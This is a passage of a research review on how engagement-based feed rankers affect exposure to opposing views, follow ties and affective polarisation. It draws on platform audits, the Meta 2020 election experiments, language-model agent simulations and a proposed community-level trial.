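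The pattern also changes with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts around Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, both in July 2024. Hostility to opponents normally predicted engagement best, but expressions of solidarity with one's own side became more predictive immediately after these events.

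Field studies on Facebook give more direct evidence for the hostile case. According to ERIM's *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content*, researchers showed paid political posts to more than half a million Americans. People were more likely to engage with a post for a cause that conflicted with their ideology, such as gun control for conservatives, than with one that matched it. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* calls this a "confrontation effect". PsyPost's *The confrontation effect revealed* quotes Daniel Mochon, who led the research, as saying that in some situations users were four times more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. At that ratio, cross-cutting posts in the example would go from half of the feed to 80 per cent in one round.

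What the ranker learns also depends on which reactions it counts. In *How do climate change skeptics engage with opposing views?*, Oswald and Bright (2021) studied more than 50,000 posts in a Reddit forum for people who doubt climate change. Posts that contradicted the forum's outlook received more comments but lower scores from users' votes. A ranker would have moved these posts up if it rewarded comments and down if it rewarded votes. Users who engaged with the opposing posts were also more likely to return to the forum, so a platform designed to increase return visits might keep showing those posts.

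People seem to favour their own side more in what they like and share than in what they read. In *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) had participants in Britain and the United States spend two minutes on a mock social media site, where the feed mixed equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts in random order. Each post showed about 100 characters until the participant clicked "Read more". Across the four studies combined, participants' ideology predicted what they liked and shared much more strongly than what they opened. A ranker that learned only from likes and shares would therefore underestimate people's interest in the other side, and would probably narrow their feeds faster than one that also learned from what they opened. On a real platform, however, political cues may be more obvious, and people may skip more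 opposing posts without opening them.

People can also see news from the other side because their own side shares it. Magrin, Kobellarz and colleagues (2026) found that when Facebook pages shared news far from their usual political leaning, the accompanying text tended to be more toxic and the reactions more mixed. Counting links to the other side's news would classify these posts as diverse exposure, even though readers may mainly have seen attacks on that news.

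### What did audits of Twitter and X find?

Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets the engagement ranker selected, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

The ranker selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents than those in the chronological feed, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, users felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own. Users also said they wanted the ranker's political tweets less, rating them 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the ranker kept people on the site for longer.

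Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by what people say they want to see, picking the ten tweets that each user rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about the same amount towards opponents. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed more pleasant and still reduce the cross-cutting share. Breaking ties in the ratings in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per user, half of which the engagement ranker had already selected, so a larger pool might have included more civil tweets from opponents.

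Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi measured political selection more directly in France in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023). They recorded the feeds of 463 volunteers in spring 2023 and compared them with all the tweets from many of the accounts the volunteers followed. An amplification of zero means a group of accounts appeared in proportion to its share of those tweets. The table shows the results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

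| Volunteers | Accounts close to their own views | Accounts further to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Far left (51 people) | +22% (5 to 43) | −11% (−33 to 12) |
| Left and centre-left (92) | +21% (11 to 33) | −31% (−46 to −20) |
| Centre-right (33) | −24% (−44 to −3) | +88% (31 to 168) |

The feeds of left-wing volunteers fit the first case in the example, but those of centre-right volunteers do not. There were too few far-right volunteers to analyse. The participants were all volunteers who used Twitter on a computer, so the results may not hold for other users. Among accounts in general, Twitter roughly doubled the visibility of those in the user's own small cluster of the follower network. It also amplified toxic tweets by 49 per cent.

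An amplification of 22 per cent is far from the extremes in the example. If half of the tweets by followed accounts came from the far left, this amplification would raise their share of the feed to about 61 per cent, and the ratio of far-left to other tweets would rise from 1 to about 1.56. If the ranker had multiplied the ratio by 1.56 in every round, it would have passed 80 after ten rounds, leaving all other accounts about 1 per cent of the feed. Twitter had been ranking feeds for years by then, so something must have restrained the loop. Bouchaud and colleagues describe possible restraints, such as a preference for recent tweets and for accounts that rarely post. Tweets with the highest reply rates almost vanished from feeds.

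But the comparison covers only tweets from accounts the volunteers already followed, and earlier ranking may have influenced whom they chose to follow. About 37 per cent of the tweets in the feed came from accounts they did not follow, and these were politically more varied. A ranker may therefore favour similar accounts among those a user already follows and still introduce the user to more distant ones.

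In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest engagement as a possible explanation for the hostile case. They recorded the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and used software to identify the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or concern for others. People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the ranker tended to promote values that users held less strongly, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

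Replies are the likely cause. People liked and reposted material that matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies tended slightly toward material that conflicted with their values. Only 6.8 per cent of recorded reactions were replies, but Epstein and colleagues cite Twitter's 2023 code, which gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that weight, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total if every other reaction counted as much as a like. Users who argue with posts they dislike could then receive more of them. The researchers call this a "flywheel" and stress that nobody has yet tested it causally. Their data include only 961 reactions from 149 people, and a post expressing a value that a user rejects need not come from someone in the other camp.

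### When the ranker changes what people want

The example so far has treated people's tastes as fixed, but the ranker may change them. Suppose that each round makes people 5 per cent more likely to engage with similar posts. Their engagement rate with those posts rises from 10 to 15.5 per cent by the tenth round, and cross-cutting posts end up with about 1 per cent of the feed, instead of the 10 per cent they get when tastes stay fixed.

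A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period can improve its results by making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, examined this with simulated users whose preferences shifted in response to recommendations. They scored the recommendations against three sets of preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | Trained for engagement only | Trained with a penalty for shifting preferences |
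|---|---|---|
| Those users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system trained only for engagement did better by the usual measure (the first row), but users would have seen no value in its recommendations before it changed their preferences. The penalty reduced that apparent success by about 30 per cent, but the resulting recommendations scored well on all three measures.

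The figures come from training the system on the simulated users' true responses. The system also worked when the researchers had to estimate those responses, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. Real people are a harder case, because nobody can observe what they would have wanted without the recommender. A platform also has to decide which changes count as harmful, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

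A similar loop can affect opinions. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* describes a model by Rossi and colleagues in which a user prefers news that fits their views and a news aggregator maximises engagement. They proved that the user's opinions then tend to become more extreme. Neither model includes ties, but people who grow to prefer their own side more would probably follow fewer opponents, which would raise *w*.

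### Simulated platforms and their limits

Audits record the loop at one moment, so some researchers have built artificial platforms to watch it run. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a platform whose 500 users are language models. Each agent plays a person from an American election survey, with a party, an age, an occupation and hobbies. Over 10,000 steps, agents write posts, repost them and follow other accounts. An agent sees ten posts at a time, five from accounts it follows and five popular ones from accounts it does not follow.

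The agents mostly followed their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, the share of ties between groups minus the share within groups. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, which corresponds to an *x* of 8 per cent. They attribute the separation to reposts. Agents discover new accounts through reposts by accounts they already follow, so partisan reactions influence which ties form and what agents see next.

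They then tested six changes, each on its own:

| Change to the platform | Result |
|---|---|
| Show posts from unfollowed accounts in order of time | Attention much more evenly spread, but no less segregation, and extreme users gained influence |
| Hold back posts with many reposts | Attention somewhat more evenly spread, no measurable effect on segregation |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little effect |
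| Favour posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | E–I index of −0.74, and a weaker link between partisanship and popularity, but attention slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect on segregation |
| Hide biographies when agents decide whom to follow | Little effect on segregation |

The paper concludes that echo chambers can emerge without recommendation algorithms. The base version is weak evidence for this, because popularity determines half of its feed. The time-ordered version is a better test because it removed selection by popularity, and the agents separated just as much.

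Even the most successful change had a modest effect. It brought the index to −0.74, an *x* of 13 per cent, but one of the five original runs reached the same value without any change. Agents also followed fewer accounts in this version, 5.9 on average instead of 6.9. Cross-cutting ties per agent therefore rose only from about 0.55 to 0.77, and part of the increase in *x* came from a loss of similar ties. The authors treat their results as upper limits on what such changes could achieve, but the changes to ranking affected only the five posts from unfollowed accounts. A platform that reordered the whole feed might achieve more.

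The agents may also be more partisan than people. In the follow-back experiments by Martel and colleagues, real users favoured their own party by nearly 4 to 1, which would give an *x* of about 20 per cent if they saw both parties equally and never unfollowed anyone. In the simulated network, *x* was less than half that. Some of the difference could come from the loop, but showing agents more posts from the other party barely helped, which suggests their own choices mattered more. Two other language models produced the same general pattern, though their agents could be too partisan in the same way.

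*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to increase engagement with reliable news on 13,835 agents, each given a feed of 40 real tweets at each of 20 steps. Without any intervention, 1.1 per cent of the agents' actions involved news. Inserting two news posts into each feed raised this to 7.6 per cent, and inserting four raised it to 12.0 per cent. Presenting two news posts as posts by celebrities raised it to 15.0 per cent, and moving two to the top of the feed raised it to 40.8 per cent.

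This suggests that where a platform puts cross-cutting posts could matter more than how many it shows. Larooij and Törnberg's test of showing more posts from the other party does not rule this out. But the effect of position may be partly an artefact of using a language model to simulate users. In the unchanged feeds, the first three of the 40 posts received 70 per cent of engagement. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while a language model receives the whole feed as one long text and can give too much weight to the beginning. Li and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the effect for this reason.

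They checked one result against human behaviour. In an experiment on YouTube, each additional percentage point of news in people's recommendations raised its share of their viewing by 1.36 points. In the simulation, the corresponding increases in engagement were 1.33 points with two inserted posts and 1.11 with four. The similarity is encouraging for inserted news, although watching a video differs from liking a tweet. No comparable human experiment exists for the other two changes.

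The two simulations cannot confirm each other's findings on ties. Li and colleagues gave their agents an age, a gender and a level of education but no party. They also drew every new feed at random, so following an account had no effect on what an agent saw later. Larooij and Törnberg did let follows affect later feeds, but they compared the outcome only with broad patterns on real platforms, such as partisan clusters and a few dominant accounts. Both simulations are useful for deciding which changes to try on people first, but neither can yet predict how far a change would move *x* on a real platform.

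### What could a ranker optimise instead?

A platform can choose to have its ranker maximise something other than engagement. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that promote understanding between opposing groups over posts that merely provoke a reaction. One version ranks posts by their text. Larooij and Törnberg, for example, favoured posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning.

Another version scores a post by who approves of it. Suppose 20 per cent of one camp and nobody in the other would like post A, while 8 per cent of each camp would like post B. If the camps are the same size, 10 per cent of people overall would like A and 8 per cent would like B, so an engagement ranker puts A first. A bridging ranker could score each post by its approval in the less favourable camp. A would then score zero and B 8 per cent, so B would come first. Unlike the version that scores the text,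 this one requires an estimate of which camp people belong to.

Neither version optimizes ties directly. A bridging feed might contain little hostility and still introduce people to few opponents, because someone in the user's own camp can write a civil post that both sides like. To raise *x*, a platform could give extra weight to cross-cutting posts or to predicted follows between camps.

A constant extra weight is hard to get right, though. If cross-cutting posts have an engagement rate of 8 per cent and similar posts have a rate of 10 per cent, multiplying the cross-cutting rate by 1.25 exactly offsets the difference. With a multiplier of 1.2, cross-cutting posts would slowly disappear, and with 1.3 they would slowly take over the feed. The platform would have to keep adjusting the weight as the mix changed.

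*Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* works out adjustments of this kind for opinions. Its ranker adjusts over time who can interact with whom, based on their opinions, to bring a polarised population closer together. The paper also simulates using the same method to push the whole population towards one end of the opinion scale.

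## What happened when real feeds were changed?

Changing a real feed reliably changes what people see, but the effects on attitudes have been small at most. These effects seem to depend more on how hostile the posts are than on which political side they come from. Only one of the large experiments checked whether a new feed led people to follow different accounts, and none reported the cross-cutting share of ties, *x*.

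Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran two of the experiments with outside academics during the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) kept the ranking but moved down everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. An earlier experiment, *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021), offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets.

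Researchers ran three newer experiments without the platforms' help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how many hostile political posts X users saw (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankers on three platforms at once (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

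Degrees in the table are points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). SD stands for standard deviations.

| Experiment | Platform | Sample | Length | Change | Exposure | Ties | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Facebook | 37,494 at the start, 17,130 at follow-up | About 2 months, 2018 | Offer of subscriptions to news outlets | In two weeks, 31 extra posts from opposing outlets or 64 from congenial ones | About half accepted a subscription; ties between people not measured | Gap in feeling between the parties 0.96 degrees smaller among subscribers to opposing outlets; no change in political opinions |
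| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Consenting American adults | 3 months, 2020 | Newest posts first | On Facebook, like-minded sources 48.1% instead of 53.7%, cross-cutting 18.7% instead of 20.7% | No tie outcome reported | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months, 2020 | Like-minded sources moved down | Like-minded 36.2% instead of 53.7%, cross-cutting 27.9% instead of 20.7% | Not measured | No measurable change on eight outcomes |
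| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 4,965 | 7 weeks, 2023 | Ranked or chronological feed | More conservative posts in the ranked feed, far fewer from news outlets | More follows of conservative accounts when the ranker was switched on, no change when it was switched off | Views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative when switched on; no change in polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1,256 | 10 days, 7 of them with changed feeds, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile political posts | Hostile posts down 91% or up 23% | Not measured | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
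| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | 9,386 | Up to 6 months, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankers | Posts reordered, replaced or added; cross-cutting share not reported | No tie outcome reported | Affective polarisation 0.027 SD lower |

### Whose posts did people see?

Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one in late 2020. The exposure figures, which Iyer (2023) quotes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, leave out sources without a clear political leaning. Of the posts from like-minded and cross-cutting sources, 28 per cent came from cross-cutting sources in both feeds. The ranker favoured sources with a clear leaning over mixed ones, but it hardly altered the balance between like-minded and cross-cutting sources.

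Another experiment in the same project removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Like-minded sources fell to 51.1 per cent and cross-cutting sources to 19.7 per cent. Cross-cutting sources therefore again made up 28 per cent of the two combined, even though the proportion of political news fell by more than half, according to Scimex, a science news service. On Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform, reposts separated the parties. If reshared posts do the same on Facebook, it is probably through the new ties people form after seeing them, which this comparison of feeds would miss.

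These averages cover all posts, most of which have nothing to do with politics. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a researcher's commentary on the 2020 studies, points to a result in Guess and colleagues' supplement. Although the ranked feed contained more from like-minded sources than the chronological feed across all posts, it contained less when only political content was counted. This is evidence against the idea that Facebook's ranker was keeping people from seeing political disagreement.

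Nyhan and colleagues changed the balance much more. Among posts from the two camps, the share from cross-cutting sources rose from 28 to 44 per cent. Participants saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, down from 143, but only about 16 more cross-cutting ones. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap than cross-cutting sources did. Nyhan and colleagues explain that feeds draw mostly on accounts people already follow, few of which belong to the other side. A ranker that can only reorder posts from existing ties cannot show people much from a camp they have few ties with.

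Participants also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw (by 0.13 SD for comments and reshares) and slightly less likely to engage with cross-cutting ones. A ranker that learned from these reactions would have started to move like-minded posts back up, counteracting the change. If people tire of their own side's posts, the same response would also slow a feed's drift toward like-minded posts. However, the like-minded posts that still appeared after the demotion may have been the most appealing ones, which would raise their engagement rate without any change in people's tastes.

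Levy's experiment shows that a new tie doesn't guarantee exposure. In the two weeks after the offer, participants offered congenial outlets saw twice as many extra posts from those outlets as participants offered opposing outlets saw from theirs. The American Economic Association's *Is social media making America more polarized?* attributes parts of the gap to the algorithm, the subscriptions people took up and how much they used Facebook. Levy found that even when people had subscribed to an opposing outlet, the algorithm was less likely to show them its posts.

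The extra posts were also few. *Does diverse news decrease polarization*, a discussion of the experiment, gives a total of 2,335 posts in two weeks for the control group, so 31 extra posts from opposing outlets would be little more than 1 per cent of a typical feed. Counting subscriptions would make the change in people's information look much larger than it was.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

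The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that time, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud and other inflammatory material. Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ranked feed as it was at the time, and did not report these changes in their paper.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. The share of news views from untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in the months after the election. Guess and colleagues had found that content from such sources made up a 40.9 per cent smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24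 per cent throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22 per cent, roughly half as large.

That calculation is rough because the drop did not cover the whole experiment, the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and, as Bagchi and colleagues note, a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The dates of most of the measures are also secret. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped to write, that covers 12 of the 63. Facebook withdrew several of these around the start of December, so the ranked feed probably changed at least twice during the experiment. Guess and colleagues stand by their results and point out that they had warned against simple readings of them.

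The dispute is mainly about misinformation, and Bagchi and colleagues did not estimate any effect on the balance between the camps. The dispute matters for polarisation because an unusually calm ranked feed would differ less from a chronological one, making any effect on attitudes harder to detect. This is less of a problem for Nyhan and colleagues' comparison, since both of their groups used the ranked feed and presumably received the same measures. But their result also describes Facebook at a time when the company was trying hard to calm the platform.

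### Did attitudes change?

Nyhan and colleagues' null result bears directly on the models in which opinions change, because participants saw more of the other side for three months. Their estimates rule out a change of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight main measures, including affective polarisation. If contact with the other camp usually had a strong effect, either repelling people or drawing them together, hostility should have changed.

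Neither happened, perhaps because the extra contact had so little to do with politics. Political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, so a typical "cross-cutting" post may have been a birthday photo from someone who votes differently. People also get information from places other than Facebook. And the experiment only reduced like-minded content. Nyhan and colleagues chose not to increase it, for ethical reasons, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if a platform did.

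Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by their content, not their author. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile. They made up about 11 per cent of participants' feeds before the experiment.

Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The posts the researchers added agreed with the participant's own politics, so feelings towards the other party worsened without any additional contact with its members. A platform could therefore make its users more or less hostile without any change in *x* or the cross-cutting share of their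 feeds.

It is unclear how long this lasts. Anger and sadness changed when people answered questions inside the feed, but not in the survey after the experiment, and the survey on warmth came just a day after the changed feeds ended. Stray and colleagues' experiment is more useful here because it went on for months. Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The changes were:

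- moving up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- doing the same while moving down insults and moral outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

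All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but only two were statistically significant on their own: those for the ranker that moved constructive posts up and hostile posts down (0.042 SD) and the ranker that added news (0.044 SD). The first effect was not statistically distinguishable from that of the ranker that only moved constructive posts up, and it is too early to say which ranker works best.

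Nyhan and colleagues would probably have noticed an effect as large as Stray and colleagues' pooled effect. That effect is far below the 0.12 SD that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, but they put the smallest effect on affective polarisation that they could detect in their sample at 0.019 SD. Lowering the number of like-minded posts therefore seems to reduce polarisation less than changing the kind of posts people see, although the platforms and the elections also differed between the studies.

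Part of Stray and colleagues' polarisation index measured how comfortable people would be with having friends from the other party. If a changed feed makes people more comfortable with such friendships, it could lower *w*, their preference for their own camp in forming and keeping ties. But Stray and colleagues did not report whether anyone made such a friend. They also found no significant effect on empathy between the parties or on support for partisan violence.

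Changing the feeds had little effect on how long participants used the platforms. They spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. These results cover only desktop computers, because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

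*Consensus or conflict?* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026) found a similar imbalance in a review of 60 studies of recommender systems published between 2020 and 2025. The evidence that recommenders affect what people see was more extensive and more direct than the evidence that they polarise people, and the findings on polarisation varied more between studies. Some of this may be because the main search terms included "filter bubble", "echo chamber" and "selective exposure" but not "polarisation", although a second search with that word did not change the review's conclusions.

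Only 14 of the 60 studies in the review directly showed a feedback loop, in which people's reactions to one set of recommendations affect the next, and Sadiq and Shukla counted computer models of this loop as direct evidence. So the loop, which many theories of fragmentation depend on, has had little testing on real people. Sadiq and Shukla also found that studies of more diverse recommendations did not establish any lasting change in people's networks.

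### Did people follow different accounts?

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this. Before it began, 76 per cent of participants used X's ranked feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so some people moved to the ranked feed, some moved to the chronological feed and the rest kept the feed they had. After about seven weeks, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 of the participants followed.

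Switching the ranker on changed whom people followed. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not (difference 3.7 percentage points, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0). Conservative activists accounted for the entire increase in follows of political activists. Follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly.

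Switching the ranker off made no detectable difference. Among people who started with the ranked feed, about 10 per cent followed a conservative account whether or not they kept the ranker. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following the accounts they found through the ranker after it is gone. This would also help explain why the chronological feed had no effect on attitudes in the 2020 study, since Facebook's ranker had already had years to influence whom people followed.

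This is what we would expect from the balance between old and new ties, because removing a ranker does not remove existing ties. They disappear only as fast as people unfollow accounts, which may take years if people like what those accounts post.

The evidence that the ranker's effect lasts after people switch it off is indirect. The experiment did not track anyone who switched the ranker on, found new accounts and then switched it off again. The comparison of people who switched it off with people who kept it shows only that the accounts they followed were similar on average. This could also happen if people who switched it off dropped some accounts and added others of the same kind. People who had already chosen the chronological feed may also respond to a ranker differently than other people do. Adjusting for age, education and other known traits did not remove the difference between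 switching on and switching off, but unmeasured traits could still explain some of it.

The new follows did affect what people would see without the ranker. Chronological feeds show only posts from followed accounts, so Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranker on with those of people who had not. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher among those who had switched it on, an increase of 60 per cent. The data come from the small minority who installed the researchers' browser extension, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

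These results don't show whether *x* rose or fell, because following a conservative activist adds a cross-cutting tie for a Democrat but a same-side tie for a Republican. Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political content that Democrats saw in the ranked feed and 5.4 per cent in the chronological feed. For Republicans and independents together, the figures were 54.2 and 52.4 per cent. The ranker thus showed Democrats more from the other side and many Republicans slightly more from their own. The changes in political views seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents. If the new follows did too, many of them were probably ties within a camp. Settling this would require matching each follow to the follower's politics, and the sample of people who switched the ranker on was small for that.

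Following an activist is also a different kind of tie from a friendship, since the activist need not follow back. According to Iyer's summary of another study in the 2020 project, Facebook content from Pages and groups was far more politically segregated than content from friends, which suggests that people choose friends less politically than they choose what to follow. A single figure for *x* that combined all these ties could hide opposite trends.

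### Why individual trials can miss network effects

Every experiment in the table changed the feeds of scattered individuals for six months or less, while the models describe whole networks over years. Three differences between the experiments and the models matter, and they don't all affect the results in the same direction.

The simplest possibility is that the trials were too short. In the earlier example of a recommender that switches from 50 to 86 per cent cross-cutting suggestions, the cross-cutting share of ties, *x*, eventually rises from 14 to 50 per cent, but it is only about 16 per cent after seven weeks and about 20 per cent after six months. A trial as long as Gauthier and colleagues' could easily miss an effect that would eventually more than triple *x*. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured the lasting effect of their rankers, because users usually adjust to a new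 algorithm within about three months. That may be true of how people use a feed, but their ties can take much longer to settle.

A tie also involves two people, and usually only one of them is in the treatment group. Suppose a new recommender leads each treated user to start two extra friendships across camps, with treated or untreated partners. If the platform treats half its users at random, each treated user gains an average of three friendships, two they started and one that another treated user started with them. Each untreated user gains an average of one. The difference between the groups is two, but if the platform treated everyone, each user would gain four, so a trial on individuals would measure only half of the full effect.

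The third difference is that a trial on individuals would largely miss overshoot, the effect that makes Schelling's model interesting. Overshoot arises because one person's move changes the surroundings of others. Treated and untreated people share the same forums and many of the same contacts, so a cascade of departures would affect both groups and largely cancel out when researchers compare them. Researchers could correctly find that the new feed made each treated person only slightly more likely to leave, yet miss that the forum would tip if everyone had that feed.

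Changes in what people post raise the same problem. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds in 2020 still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked. Milli and colleagues add that such a trial cannot capture how a ranker changes what people write. Stray and colleagues expect these wider effects to help, because less polarised people share less divisive material, and because politicians and journalists would adapt to a ranker that rewarded constructive posts. This is plausible for hostility, but even the direction of the effect on ties is harder to predict, since a feed that most people find more pleasant might still drive one camp away.

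### A test with whole communities

A better test would randomise communities instead of individuals. A platform could choose, say, 100 universities or towns where most people's ties are local, and give everyone in a community the same recommender. Some communities would keep the current system, some would get more suggestions to connect with people in the other camp, and others would get an extra step that makes people pause before ending a tie. Each community would have to contain both camps. If researchers instead used software to find the most tightly connected clusters in the network, the camps might end up in separate clusters, with hardly any ties between camps inside them to study.

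An experiment could measure how much other people's feeds matter by giving the new recommender to everyone in some communities, half the people in others, and nobody in the rest. If people with the new recommender formed more cross-cutting ties where all their neighbours had it than where only half did, the difference would come from their neighbours' feeds. Comparing people without it in the half-treated communities with people in the untreated communities would show how far the effects spill over.

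The researchers should record when each tie forms, when it ends and who ended it, instead of only comparing lists of contacts at the end of the experiment. In the example above, *x* takes years to change fully, but *q*, the share of *new* ties that cross camps, would jump from 25 to 67 per cent at once. A few months of data could therefore provide good estimates of *q* and of μ_d and μ_s, the rates at which the two kinds of tie end. The balance formula then predicts where *x* will settle. Continuing the experiment for two or three years would test that prediction and show whether the rates change as the network does.

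The test would also have to track people who leave the platform. If *x* rose because the most partisan users had quit, the platform would look more mixed even if the community as a whole were not. Researchers could regularly survey both those who leave and those who stay about their friends off the platform and their feelings towards the other side.

Such an experiment would need many people, because members of the same community resemble and influence one another. If each of the 100 communities had 1,000 members, and 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes were between communities, the 100,000 participants would provide about as much information as 2,000 unrelated people. Adding more communities would help far more than adding members to each. Each additional version of the recommender would need many communities of its own, so it would be sensible to narrow the options with simulated users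 first, as Li and colleagues suggest.

Only a platform could run this experiment, because a browser extension reaches only the volunteers who install it. Jackson reports that Meta had no similar partnership for the 2024 election and had made independent research harder. The experiment also raises an ethical problem, because a researcher could hardly get consent from every member of a town. Limiting the changes to suggestions that people can ignore would reduce the risk, and so would a rule for stopping early if people were being harmed, like the one Nyhan and colleagues had in 2020.

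Communities that were already divided would be the best places to test the fragmentation theory. When *x*, the share of ties that are cross-cutting, is small, it rises if *q*/*x* is greater than μ_d/μ_s and otherwise keeps falling. If 5 per cent of a community's ties are cross-cutting and these end twice as fast as ties within a camp, *x* will recover if more than about 10 per cent of new ties cross between the camps. Researchers could check whether the current recommender reaches that level in these communities, and whether a different one does.
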